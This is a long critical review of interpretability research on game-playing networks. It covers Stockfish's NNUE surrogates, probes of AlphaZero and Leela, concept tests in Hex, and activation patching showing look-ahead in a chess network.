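Stockfish 14.1 contained both a handcrafted evaluation and an NNUE, so Pálsson and Björnsson could compare the two on the same positions without any search. They drew 100,000 positions at random from a dataset that Leela had generated and fitted a weighted sum of the handcrafted evaluation's thirteen terms to the NNUE's evaluations.

The measure of fit was r², the share of the variation in the evaluations that the formula explains. It is 1 for a perfect imitation and 0 for a formula that always gives the average. The handcrafted evaluation is the sum of the formula's terms, so those terms explain all of its variation, but they explained less than half of the variation in the NNUE's evaluations.

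Pálsson and Björnsson estimated each term's contribution using its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that divides a joint result among the players who produced it. Here, it is the average rise in r², the share of variation explained, when the term is added to the formula, taken over all the orders in which the terms can be added. Suppose r² is 0.30 with mobility alone, 0.25 with space alone, and 0.35 with both. Mobility adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.20. The value for space is 0.15, and the two add up to the total of 0.35.

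The largest shares were these:

| Term | NNUE | Handcrafted |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |

No other term had a share above 0.012 in either column. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the NNUE puts less weight on material and more on dynamic features such as passed pawns. The conclusion about passed pawns is sound, but the one about material is doubtful. All thirteen shares add up to 1.000 for the handcrafted evaluation and only 0.749 for the NNUE, so most of the NNUE's shares are smaller because the terms explain it less well. Material makes up almost the same proportion of the explained part in both, at 55 per cent for the NNUE and 57 per cent for the handcrafted evaluation.

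The total of 0.749 also conflicts with the reported fit, because Shapley shares of r² should add up to the r² of the full formula, which Pálsson and Björnsson put below 0.5. It is therefore safer to read the shares as a ranking than as exact amounts. King safety still stands out, as it accounts for 8.6 per cent of the handcrafted evaluation but only 2.5 per cent of the explained part of the NNUE's.

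In a separate fit with simpler features, the NNUE rated a side higher if it had two bishops, connected rooks or control of an open file, or if its opponent had doubled pawns. This agrees with ordinary chess teaching.

### Does the network judge king safety better?

Pálsson and Björnsson infer that the NNUE has found an "alternative and more effective way" of judging king safety. The low share does not support this by itself, because it shows only that the two evaluations differ, not which of them is right. The share would also be low if the handcrafted term were perfect and the network's evaluation did not reflect king safety at all.

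Playing strength is another piece of evidence. Stockfish gained 80 Elo points when it adopted the NNUE, which corresponds to an expected score of 61 per cent against the earlier version. The network slowed the search slightly, so the gain must have come from better evaluations. But the gain reflects play in every kind of position, so the network could still judge king safety no better than before, or even worse.

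Pálsson and Björnsson obtained more direct evidence by inspecting, by hand, positions in which the two evaluations gave a clear advantage to opposite sides. These are good test positions because at least one evaluation must be badly wrong in each. The NNUE was better at recognising forks (attacks on two pieces at once), mating attacks and pawns about to promote. The handcrafted evaluation often overestimated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, and the NNUE was more realistic about such attacks.

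This only partly supports their inference. They describe common themes in the positions but do not count how often each evaluation was right. The positions also came from a dataset for training Stockfish's networks, so the NNUE may have learned from some of them.

A bigger problem is that forks and mating attacks are mostly tactical, and Stockfish normally handles them through search. McGrath and colleagues point out that Stockfish searches further ahead during exchanges, so its handcrafted evaluation does not need to include what the search will find. Comparing the two evaluations without search therefore puts the handcrafted one at a disadvantage in these positions. The result shows that a small network can recognise some tactics without search, which is impressive, but it is not evidence of better positional judgement.

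The narrower claim that remains is that the handcrafted term exaggerates immediate attacks by rooks and queens more than the network does. This is plausible and easy to test. A researcher could collect quiet positions where the king-safety term is large and the two evaluations favour opposite sides, play each position out many times with a strong engine unrelated to either evaluation, and compare how often each evaluation predicted the winner.

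### Why the weights are hard to read

The terms of an evaluation tend to rise and fall together. A side with more space usually has more mobile pieces, and a blocked bishop lowers two terms at once. This makes the weight on any single term hard to interpret.

Suppose a network's evaluation is exactly 0.4x + 0.3y, where x is mobility and y is space, both scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6. If a researcher leaves out space, the fitted weight on mobility is not 0.4 but

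0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58

because mobility now also stands in for the missing term. McGrath and colleagues used only six of Stockfish's terms, so their weights may include the effects of passed pawns and other features that they left out.

When Pav added separate terms for passed pawns, the weight of an ordinary pawn fell, because it had included the extra value of the passed ones. The weights of rooks and queens also changed, although he counted those pieces as before. On the new scale, a passed pawn one step from promotion was worth almost exactly as much as a knight.

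Including every term creates a different problem, because the weights of highly correlated terms are hard to tell apart. If the correlation between mobility and space were 0.95, the formulas 0.4 × mobility + 0.3 × space and 0.6 × mobility + 0.1 × space would typically differ by only 0.06, while the evaluations would vary by about 0.7. A little noise could then determine which formula fits better, even though one gives space three times the weight of the other.

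Shapley values divide credit between overlapping terms, but they do not show which term the network uses. They can also conflict with the weights, as in the NNUE's surrogate, where the winnable term had a smaller weight than in the handcrafted evaluation but a larger Shapley share. Overlap probably explains this, since winnable reduces the score in certain endings and its value therefore depends on the score before the reduction.

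An evaluation can also use a term that has only a small share of r². The handcrafted evaluation is known to include all thirteen terms in full, yet its bishops term has a share of only 0.003. That term changes the total little in most positions, but it could decide the judgement in a position like the one with the blocked bishop. Shares of r² are averages, but positional understanding often depends on features that matter a great deal in a few positions.

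### The value of a single piece

Recent work avoids named terms and asks how much one piece contributes to one position. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, define the value of a piece x in a position P as

v(x) = E(P) − E(P without x)

where E is the evaluation of Stockfish 17 after a search. They calculated more than 12 million such values from grandmaster games played in 2023. The typical values in pawns were 3.29 for a knight, 3.54 for a bishop, 3.77 for a rook and 5.14 for a queen.

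The rook and queen values are far below the textbook ones. Tang and colleagues suggest that this comes from Stockfish's scale, which its developers now tie to the probability of winning. Losing a knight is usually enough to lose the game, so losing a queen cannot lower the evaluation by three times as much. The figures therefore do not show that Stockfish undervalues queens.

They also trained a network to predict the value of a piece. With only the piece's type, colour and square as input, its average error was 78 centipawns. With the whole board as input, the error fell to 65. In one example, the network valued a Black bishop on g7 at 453 centipawns when it faced a wall of White pawns, and at 950 when it took part in an attack. Without the rest of the board, the prediction was 539 in both cases. Stockfish's evaluations evidently differ enough between good and bad bishops for another network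 to learn the difference.

Removing one piece at a time can miss how pieces work together. Suppose either of two knights is enough to stop an attack. Removing one changes nothing, so each knight gets a value of zero, although losing both would lose the game. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, addresses this with Shapley values, treating the pieces as the players who share the result. The value of piece i is

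φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where n is the number of pieces apart from the kings, S is any set of them that does not include i, and f is White's winning probability, converted from the engine's evaluation of a board with only those pieces and the kings. The sum runs over every possible S. In the example with the knights, each gets half the credit for stopping the attack. With only the two kings on the board f is 0.5, and the values of all the pieces add up to the difference between 0.5 and the evaluation of the real position.

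Spinnato sampled at most 10,000 boards for each position and gave Stockfish 17.1 a tenth of a second per board. In one position, a Black rook hemmed in by pawns contributed 0.32 to Black's chances, while White's freer rook contributed 0.56 to White's. In an endgame from 2016, a knight got a higher value than a bishop blocked by its own pawns. That endgame has 16 pieces besides the kings, so keeping or removing each one gives 65,536 possible boards.

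The method can also reveal differences between engines whose overall evaluations agree. In a position from one of the 2018 games between AlphaZero and Stockfish, both Stockfish and Leela evaluated White as better. Stockfish valued White's rook on f6 much more highly than Black's queen on h8, while Leela gave the two pieces similar importance.

These numbers describe the real position only indirectly because, as Spinnato acknowledges, they are averages over many boards, most of which could never arise in the game. Part of the trapped rook's 0.32 might come from boards without the pawns that trap it. When a board is illegal, the program changes the side to move or, if that fails, counts the position as a draw. Both studies also let the engine search, so a piece can score highly because it takes part in a checkmate a few moves away. Repeating the calculation with the network's evaluation without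 search would come closer to measuring its judgement.

### Five centuries of first moves

Opening choices allow a comparison with human judgement that does not depend on anyone's list of terms. McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's policy at different stages of training with recorded human games since the fifteenth century. They measured how widely the first moves were spread using entropy:

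H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of each move. White has 20 possible first moves, and equal shares give an entropy of 4.32 bits. If everyone played the same move, it would be zero. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally popular moves that would produce the same spread.

| Player | Period | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
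| Humans | End of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero | Before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero | After a million steps | 2.86 | 7.3 |

Early human players nearly always advanced the king's pawn to e4 and later generations added alternatives, whereas AlphaZero started with every move equally likely and discarded the bad ones. Four common replies to e4 began with a fifth of the policy's probability, as expected by chance for four of twenty moves. Their share grew quickly to four fifths between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. By then AlphaZero's value estimates already depended heavily on material, and mobility was gaining weight. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero needed these concepts before it could recognise a good opening, which fits the timing but isn't proven by it.

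The opposite trends do not show that people and AlphaZero judge openings differently. The human figures pool the games of many players, who copied each other and followed fashions, and the record for 1400 to 1800 contains only 135 games. McGrath and colleagues measured three trained AlphaZero runs separately (2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits) and averaged the results, so differences between the runs do not add to the figure. Random noise added during AlphaZero's training kept some probability on every first move, which probably explains part of its wider spread.

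The starting points also differed. The earliest recorded players already knew the value of the pieces, and nobody recorded the games of people who were still choosing moves at random. If such records existed, they might also show human openings narrowing at first.

The Ruy Lopez provides a closer comparison, because people have changed their minds about it. For a long time they considered the Berlin Defence slightly worse than the pawn move to a6. One AlphaZero run adopted the Berlin after only about 100,000 training steps, but two of the four runs in the previous section settled on the pawn move. If the runs were scored by how often they chose the reply that grandmasters currently prefer, the differences in their scores would therefore come from their random starting points.

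## Do the networks represent the concepts that human players use?

The surrogate models in the previous section could not show whether AlphaZero's early network failed to detect an exposed king or detected one and gave it little weight. To tell the difference, researchers have to measure the network's internal activity. The usual method is probing, which means training a simple model, called a probe, to predict a concept from that activity. If the probe also predicts the concept in positions it was not trained on, the activity contains information about it.

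### How a probe works

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation, counting the versions for each side and game phase separately, and programmed 116 more. One of these counts a side's pawns on the same colour squares as its only bishop. The count is 7 for Black in the blocked-bishop position from the first section.

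They calculated the concepts for positions from 100,000 human games and ran the positions through AlphaZero's network without search. The network has 20 layers, each of which turns the position into 16,384 numbers called activations. For every concept, layer and saved stage of training, they fitted a separate probe:

ĉ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

where ĉ is the predicted value of the concept, each z is an activation, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the sum into a probability. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that minimise

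average of (ĉ − c)² + λ × Σ|w|

where c is the concept's true value and λ sets the size of a penalty on the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, which makes the probe sparse, meaning that it uses only a small share of the activations.

The score comes from 30,000 positions that played no part in the fitting:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average value of the concept. For yes-or-no concepts, half of the positions have the concept and the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so guessing scores zero.

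Suppose that a layer had only three activations and that the fitted probe for pawns on the bishop's colour was ĉ = 2z₁ + 0z₂ − z₃ + 1. It might give these results for four new positions:

| z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Predicted pawns | True pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The squared errors add up to 2. The squared distances from the average of 4 add up to 20, so r² is 1 − 2/20, or 0.90.

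The probe has to be simple because every concept in the study can be calculated from the board, and a complex enough probe could do that itself, even from the raw position. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted image, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder for a person to understand. A simple probe tests whether the network has put the concept into a form that is easy to extract.

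### The controls

A high score can also have causes other than what the network learned. McGrath and colleagues therefore fitted some probes to the raw input and others to predict random numbers instead of the concept. The published version of the study adds the untrained network as a control. For many concepts, scores were low both for the raw input and for the untrained network, so the rise during training must come from what the network learned.

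The random target scored zero at every layer and stage, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. Hewitt and Liang introduced random controls for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their aim was to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave words random labels, and because the same words recur in the test, a probe that has memorised the labels does well on it. They defined a probe's selectivity as

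selectivity = accuracy on the real concept − accuracy on the random labels

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks, still presents this as the way to check whether a high score is due to the network or the probe.

McGrath and colleagues removed duplicate positions, so no test position had appeared in training. No probe can predict random numbers attached to new positions, however much it has memorised. The zero score on random labels therefore confirms that the scoring works, but it does not measure memorisation. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, notes a similar difficulty with applying random labels to whole sentences. A better control for chess would attach the random labels to something that recurs, such as each arrangement of pawns. Using a linear probe offers some protection against memorisation, since Belinkov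 reports that linear probes tend to be more selective than complex ones.

### What the probes found in AlphaZero

Once the network had trained for 64,000 steps, McGrath and colleagues could predict Stockfish 8's total score from its tenth layer with an r² above 0.75. The r² was very low at first, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. Many other concepts became easier to predict at around 32,000 steps. In the trained network, prediction scores typically rose over the first ten layers and then stayed level. This suggests that the later layers are used to choose moves or to calculate features that were not among the concepts tested.

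The probe scores for king safety, threats and mobility rose sharply at about the same time as the weights of these concepts in the surrogate model. This favours the explanation that the early network could not yet detect an exposed king, although it may already have held the information in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

Concepts that involve threats emerged gradually across layers. Each layer combines information only from nearby squares, so the network needs several layers to detect a bishop's attack along a full diagonal. The score for whether the opponent threatens immediate checkmate rose throughout the network. The network therefore represents some of the opponent's possible moves even without search.

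In well-trained networks, the scores for threats, imbalance and Stockfish's material term peaked in an early layer and then dropped. The network may use this information in an intermediate calculation and then discard it, or later layers may encode it in a more complex form. The network seems likely to discard imbalance, which had almost no weight in the surrogate model and which McGrath and colleagues could not predict from the last layer.

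Other concepts were hard to predict at any layer, and a disproportionate number of them concerned pawns. The number of pawns on the bishop's colour had a low score even at its peak, and a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. So the study did not find the concept a player would use to explain the blocked bishop.

This is weak evidence that AlphaZero lacks the concept, because a sparse probe has trouble with information spread over many squares, and there are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece. A sparse probe can miss even a simple count of material. McGrath and colleagues could predict each side's total from the raw input, but they could predict the difference between the totals only after training. That difference is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a linear probe without the sparsity penalty could have calculated it exactly.

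The main results do not depend on a single network. McGrath and colleagues got very similar results from a second training run. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) repeated the method on Leela networks with the same design as AlphaZero's. They tested eight concepts at 12 stages of training and found results strikingly similar to the originals. Five of the eight concepts concern material, checks or immediate threats. Only the three about doubled pawns and contested open files are positional, so the replication provides little evidence about positional concepts in general.

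### The largest errors

McGrath and colleagues also studied where the probe for Stockfish's total score failed. They examined the largest 0.05 per cent of its errors at the fully trained network's tenth layer, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these positions, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12, Black's queen could be taken.

Many of these positions were in the middle of an exchange of queens. Suppose Black has just captured White's queen and White can recapture. White is a queen behind, but the recapture will level the material. Stockfish's evaluation can leave the recapture to the search, but AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to account for the recapture. The mismatch therefore reflects a difference between the engines' searches, not necessarily a flaw in either evaluation.

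This explanation is a hypothesis, but the pattern is unlikely to be a result of selection, because McGrath and colleagues say that this was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they tried, and that they did not adjust the cutoff. If the explanation is correct, an imperfect score can count in the network's favour, since a perfect match would have required the network to ignore the recapture too. However, this disagreement is tactical. To find positional disagreements, a researcher would have to remove positions with pending captures and study the largest errors among the rest.

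### Correlates and thresholds

A probe may detect a different feature that usually accompanies the concept, and the result for Stockfish's total score is open to this objection. Any feature with a correlation of about 0.87 with the total would give an r² of 0.75. Material is an obvious candidate, because it accounted for more than half of the variation in a later version's handcrafted evaluation. The probe could therefore do quite well on a layer that encoded material and little else, with no information about space or weak squares. Repeating the probe on positions with equal material would show how much of the result depends on other features.

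Testing on new positions does not solve the problem, because the correlation usually holds there too. The researcher needs positions in which the concept and its correlate differ, and these can be impossible to build. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a pinned queen, which shields its own king from attack. Moving it out of danger leaves the king in check, so two concepts change at once.

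The alternative is to test whether the network uses the information by changing its activity and seeing what happens to its output. A probe can find information that a network does not use. Belinkov describes experiments in which a probe could learn to predict a property from a language model's activity even though the property was the same in every training example and therefore useless for the task. For this reason, a study of the board game Hex, covered in the next section, combined probes with tests of play.

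There is also no value of r² at which a concept counts as present. McGrath and colleagues reply that comparisons are more informative than single scores, and that a sharp rise in r² between layers or training stages is good evidence that the network calculates the concept. This is reasonable, but the probes show only that training made Stockfish's measure of king safety easier to predict from the network's activity, not that AlphaZero has the same concept of king safety as a grandmaster.

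### Labels from people

Many of the labels in the AlphaZero study are evaluations by another engine, Stockfish. Stockfish's threats term, for instance, combines the threats on the board with an estimate of how much each one matters. The probe scored fairly low on this term but high on specific threats, such as whether a side can capture the queen. AlphaZero may therefore detect the same threats as Stockfish but value them differently. Researchers can avoid this problem by using narrower, factual concepts or by taking labels from people.

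In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They used positions that experts had selected to illustrate strategic ideas. For six ideas, including knight outposts and control of the centre, their best probe was right in 77 to 86 per cent of cases. Accuracy was highest in the early layers and fell to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations.

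This conclusion is too strong. Both of the more ordinary explanations for AlphaZero's faded concepts also apply here. The sample was also small, with only 1,500 positions in the full collection, while the network produces 1,024 numbers for each part of its input in every layer. The most flexible of the three probes was right in only 57 to 67 per cent of cases. A more flexible probe should be able to extract at least as much information as a simple one, so its poor result probably means it had too few examples to learn from.

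### Words from Go commentary

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their labels from comments by Go players. They used 458,182 comments on 9,524 games in which volunteers had reviewed the play of weaker players. They trained each probe to predict from a network's activity whether the comment on a position contained a particular word. They tested 30 Go terms and, as a control, 60 other words. They probed two networks, one that had learned to imitate human moves and another, ELF OpenGo, that had learned by self-play, like AlphaZero.

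The score is the chance that, given one random position whose comment contains the word and one whose comment does not, the probe ranks the first higher. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Word | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fuseki | Opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Influence | Long-range effect of stones | 0.72 | 0.74 |
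| Thickness | Strength of a group of stones | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Sente | Initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Shape | Quality of a group of stones | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the control words. They were also easier to predict from the imitation network than from an untrained network of the same design. But the terms that were easiest to predict take little judgement to apply. A pincer is a simple local pattern, and a probe could predict "fuseki" just by detecting that the board is nearly empty. Predictions of the terms closest to positional judgement, such as influence, thickness, sente and shape, were only slightly better than chance.

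Some of the scores are low partly because comments make noisy labels. Reviewers mention things that did not happen in the game and leave out things that every player can see. When Tomlin and colleagues used programmed rules to label four patterns, including walls and cuts, the average scores were 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the Go terms. The low scores for sente and shape are therefore poor evidence that the networks lack these concepts.

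The control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than almost every Go term. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that this is because the word tends to occur together with certain Go concepts. A Go term can also score highly because of something that occurs with it, so a high score alone doesn't show that the networks represent the concept.

The probes predicted the rule-based patterns best from early layers and the Go terms best from middle and late ones. This is the reverse of what Lomasov and colleagues found in chess, so human concepts do not always become harder to predict from deeper layers. The labels may explain part of the difference, since a comment often reflects a reviewer's overall judgement.

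Asking a program to explain its moves in human players' terms is not a good substitute for probing. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), a study of language models that play Go, cites earlier work in which such models recommended good moves but misused Go terms when explaining them.

### Features without a list of concepts

A probe can only find concepts that someone has already named and labelled. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, which looks for new concepts in AlphaZero, argues that studying the program in human terms limits what people can discover. To avoid this limit, McGrath and colleagues also broke each layer's activity down into 36 recurring patterns without using any labels. Some were easy to describe, such as one in the third layer that indicated how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most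 patterns in the later layers remain unexplained.

Newer networks make this kind of search easier. Monroe and colleagues designed Chessformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so activity can be traced to a particular square. They trained a transcoder, a substitute that imitates the output of part of the network using many features, only some of which are active at once. They then described features by looking at the squares that activated them most strongly.

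Because the features are in arbitrary order, Monroe and colleagues took the first 20 from each of two layers to avoid choosing only attractive examples. Of the 38 features with published descriptions, six are labelled "not interpretable" and a seventh is only partly clear. Several of the others are positional. One responds to squares where a piece could block an enemy pawn, and another to squares that have lost the support of a pawn in the opening. Others are tactical, such as one for enemy knights that a bishop has pinned. The researchers could make sense of some features only once they knew which square had activated them.

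These features come from Maia-3, which learned to predict human moves. Finding human concepts there is less surprising than finding them in AlphaZero, which was trained without human games. The descriptions are also based on the strongest activations, so they may not fit the weaker ones. Monroe and colleagues call these results preliminary.

Monroe and colleagues also studied attention, the mechanism by which each square collects information from the others. In Chessformer, attention is the sum of a geometric part and a part that depends on the contents of the squares. For a given square, the geometric part was similar across positions (average correlation 0.77), but within one position it was almost unrelated from square to square (0.005). The content-dependent part varied more across positions (0.23) and was similar from square to square within one position (0.82). Monroe and colleagues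 conclude that the geometric part mainly captures how squares are related and the content-dependent part captures what matters in the position as a whole. In one of Leela's Chessformer networks, a geometric component covered many kinds of piece movement early in the game but mainly king movement late in the game, which fits the usual advice to activate the king in the endgame.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, applied a similar method to a Leela network and checked their descriptions of features against programmed rules. One feature appeared to mark enemy pieces that a pawn could capture. The rule held in 97.0 per cent of cases where the feature was active, and the feature was active in 86.6 per cent of cases where the rule held. Three chess players also rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently features responded to the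 same thing. The transcoder's features averaged 4.15, and the network's individual neurons averaged 2.05.

This is firmer evidence than descriptions alone, and it comes from an engine built for strength. But the features Lin and colleagues list are mostly piece locations, possible moves, captures and checks, which require little positional judgement. The method also only partly resolves the objection about unnamed knowledge. It can isolate a feature that has no name, but researchers can describe it only if it resembles something they already know. The six features Monroe and colleagues could not interpret may be meaningless by-products of the method, or they may capture something about chess that players have never named.

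## Do the networks act on what they represent?

McGrath and colleagues found human chess concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity, but a network can carry information that never affects its choice of move. Researchers use behavioural tests and interventions to check whether the information affects play. A behavioural test uses a position designed so that the player's move shows whether it can use a given concept. In an intervention, researchers change the network's internal activity and see whether its choice of move changes.

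### Forced tests in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to join a different pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain of their own stones. Stones never move or leave the board, and a game cannot end in a draw.

The first concept new players learn is the bridge. Two stones of the same colour form a bridge if they do not touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one, the owner can fill the other, so the stones are effectively connected.

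In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied nine Hex concepts in a program that another researcher had trained with AlphaZero's method on a 9 × 9 board. With a small search of 64 nodes, the trained program won 92 per cent of its games as Black against MoHex, a strong Hex program of an older kind. They also tested versions saved earlier in training.

Seven of the concepts are patterns that help their owner connect. To build a test for the bridge, Lovering and colleagues placed a Black bridge at random on an empty board and ran chains from its two stones to Black's two sides. They ran White's chains from the other two sides up to the gap in the bridge, then added as few random stones as would make the position legal. White then fills one of the gap's two cells, A. If Black fills the other, B, Black wins at once, and after any other move White wins.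 They built 100 boards like this for each concept.

The tests have to rule out slower wins because the program's training rewards a slow win as much as a fast one. In one position from a game the program played against itself, Black had three bridges that together guaranteed a win. Nearly every move had a value above 0.98 on a scale from −1 to 1, and in 49 of 100 continuations Black took more moves than necessary. A tester who expected the quickest win would wrongly conclude that the program could not use bridges. When Lovering and colleagues left out White's chains, so that a slower route also won, the program passed fewer tests.

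### Probes with shuffled boards

For the same concepts, Lovering and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer of the network with about 2,000 boards and tested it on about 500 others. The boards without the concept had the same numbers of stones, but the stones that formed the pattern were scattered.

As a control, the researchers applied one fixed random rearrangement of the cells to every board and trained a second set of probes on the network's activity for the shuffled boards. A shuffled board contains the same information as the original, but cells that were neighbours no longer are, so the network can't use what it has learned about Hex. A probe that worked out the answer without relying on the network's knowledge could do equally well on both. The measure is therefore selectivity again, with shuffled boards in place of random labels. If a probe is right on 95 per cent of real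 boards and 70 per cent of shuffled boards, 25 percentage points come from the network's knowledge of the game. This control is more informative than the random numbers in the AlphaZero study.

By the end of training, the real boards gave clearly higher accuracy for most concepts. The last layers gave the best results when the pattern was already connected to the sides, so that using it would win immediately, while the middle layers did best when it stood alone in the middle of the board. Lovering and colleagues suggest that an immediate win feeds directly into the choice of move, which the network makes in its last layers, and that recognising one takes more layers because the network has to combine information from the whole board.

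### Search used the concepts first

The program began to improve on the behavioural tests about halfway through training, and by the end it could use all seven helpful patterns to win. The full program, with search, started passing the tests before the policy did on its own. The behavioural results started to improve before the probe results did. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search finds a concept first and the network learns it later, as training pushes the policy towards the search's choices.

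This is plausible, but the early passes are weak evidence of understanding. On a bridge board the right reply ends the game, so a search that tries that reply finds the win without any knowledge of bridges. The policy's later passes are more convincing because the policy chooses moves without searching.

The order in which pass rates and probe accuracy improved is also less clear than the summary suggests. Lovering and colleagues dated each improvement by the first saved version that did 5 per cent better than at the start, and a pass rate may reach that mark more easily than a probe's accuracy. The policy's scores for the correct moves had also begun to stand out from those for other moves before the pass rates rose, so the network had some useful information before it could pass the tests.

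### Why passing is necessary but not sufficient

Lovering and colleagues describe success on their tests as necessary but not sufficient for having a concept. Success is necessary because every move except the right one loses, so a player that can use the bridge has no reason to play anything else. A program that keeps failing therefore cannot use the concept, at least on boards of this kind.

Passing these tests does not show that the program acts on the patterns it represents, because a simpler rule can produce the same moves. On all the boards for the seven patterns, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain. A player whose only rule is to block such chains could pass every test without distinguishing a bridge from any other pattern. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the program did somewhat better on some concepts than on others, which suggests that the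 differences between the patterns matter. However, the scores may differ only because some blocks are harder to see than others.

A stricter test would use boards where White has filled A but is not about to win, and where filling B is still Black's only winning move. The blocking rule does not select a move on these boards. Lovering and colleagues report that MoHex plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 × 9, so a researcher could find such boards by using it to check every reply.

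The other two concepts concern cells that a player should leave empty. A dead cell, for example, cannot affect the result no matter which player fills it. At the end of training, the program still wasted moves on such cells in about a quarter of the tests. These failures do not show that the program lacks the concept, because it is not forced to use it and can waste a move in a won position and still win. The probes also did worse on these two concepts, so the network may represent them poorly as well.

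Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the program misplays the boards on which the network fails to represent the bridge. The network's ability to represent the bridge and the program's ability to play it improved over the same period of training, but one need not have caused the other.

### Strengthening a concept inside AlphaZero

An intervention can test that link directly. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) carried one out on AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They used 14 of the 15 strategic themes in the Strategic Test Suite, a public collection of chess positions. Each theme, such as knight outposts or control of open files, has 100 positions, and the player has to find the move that fits the theme.

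Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in the activity of one layer, which is a list of weights like those of a linear probe. To strengthen the concept, they shift the layer's activity in that direction and let the later layers run as usual. AlphaZero then solved more of the positions, which would not happen if the later layers ignored the direction. However, they show the gains only in a graph.

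Of the interventions described here, this one comes closest to testing positional judgement, because the themes are strategic. But in every position used to test a theme, following that theme is a good choice. If the shift made AlphaZero put knights on outposts whenever it could, its score for knight outposts would rise too. A fair test would add positions where an outpost is available but another move is better. If the strengthened network started to fail those, the shift would have made it favour outposts without improving its judgement of when to use them.

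### Future moves inside Leela

The clearest evidence that a network uses what it represents concerns calculation. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a 15-layer Leela network run without search. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each square, so the researchers could change the information on one square without changing the rest.

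"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that a strong Leela network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook move to h4 is checkmate. The rook move is the third ply, counting White's knight move as the first. If the network looks ahead, it should have information about h4 before it chooses the knight move.

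To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered copy of each position, for instance with one piece added or removed, in which the original solution no longer worked well. They chose alterations that had a large effect on the strong network and little effect on the weak one. Then they ran the network on the original position but replaced the activity on a single square, in a single layer, with the activity from the altered copy. This technique is called activation patching. They measured its effect in log odds:

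log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the policy's probability for the correct move. Replacing the activity on the destination square of the third ply (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. For a move with a probability of 50 per cent, that means a fall to 13 per cent. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the destination of the first move. The average fall for that square was 0.55, which would take 50 per cent to 37.

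Jenner and colleagues also found part of the route the information takes. An attention head is a component that passes information between squares, with a separate weight for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares. In one head, they set to zero the single weight that carries information from the destination of the third ply to the destination of the first. In more than 10 per cent of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Removing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

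Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks among the network's 360 heads. When one of these pieces moved on the third ply, they stopped the heads for that type of piece from passing on information from the move's destination square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested. Blocking heads for the wrong type of piece had little effect.

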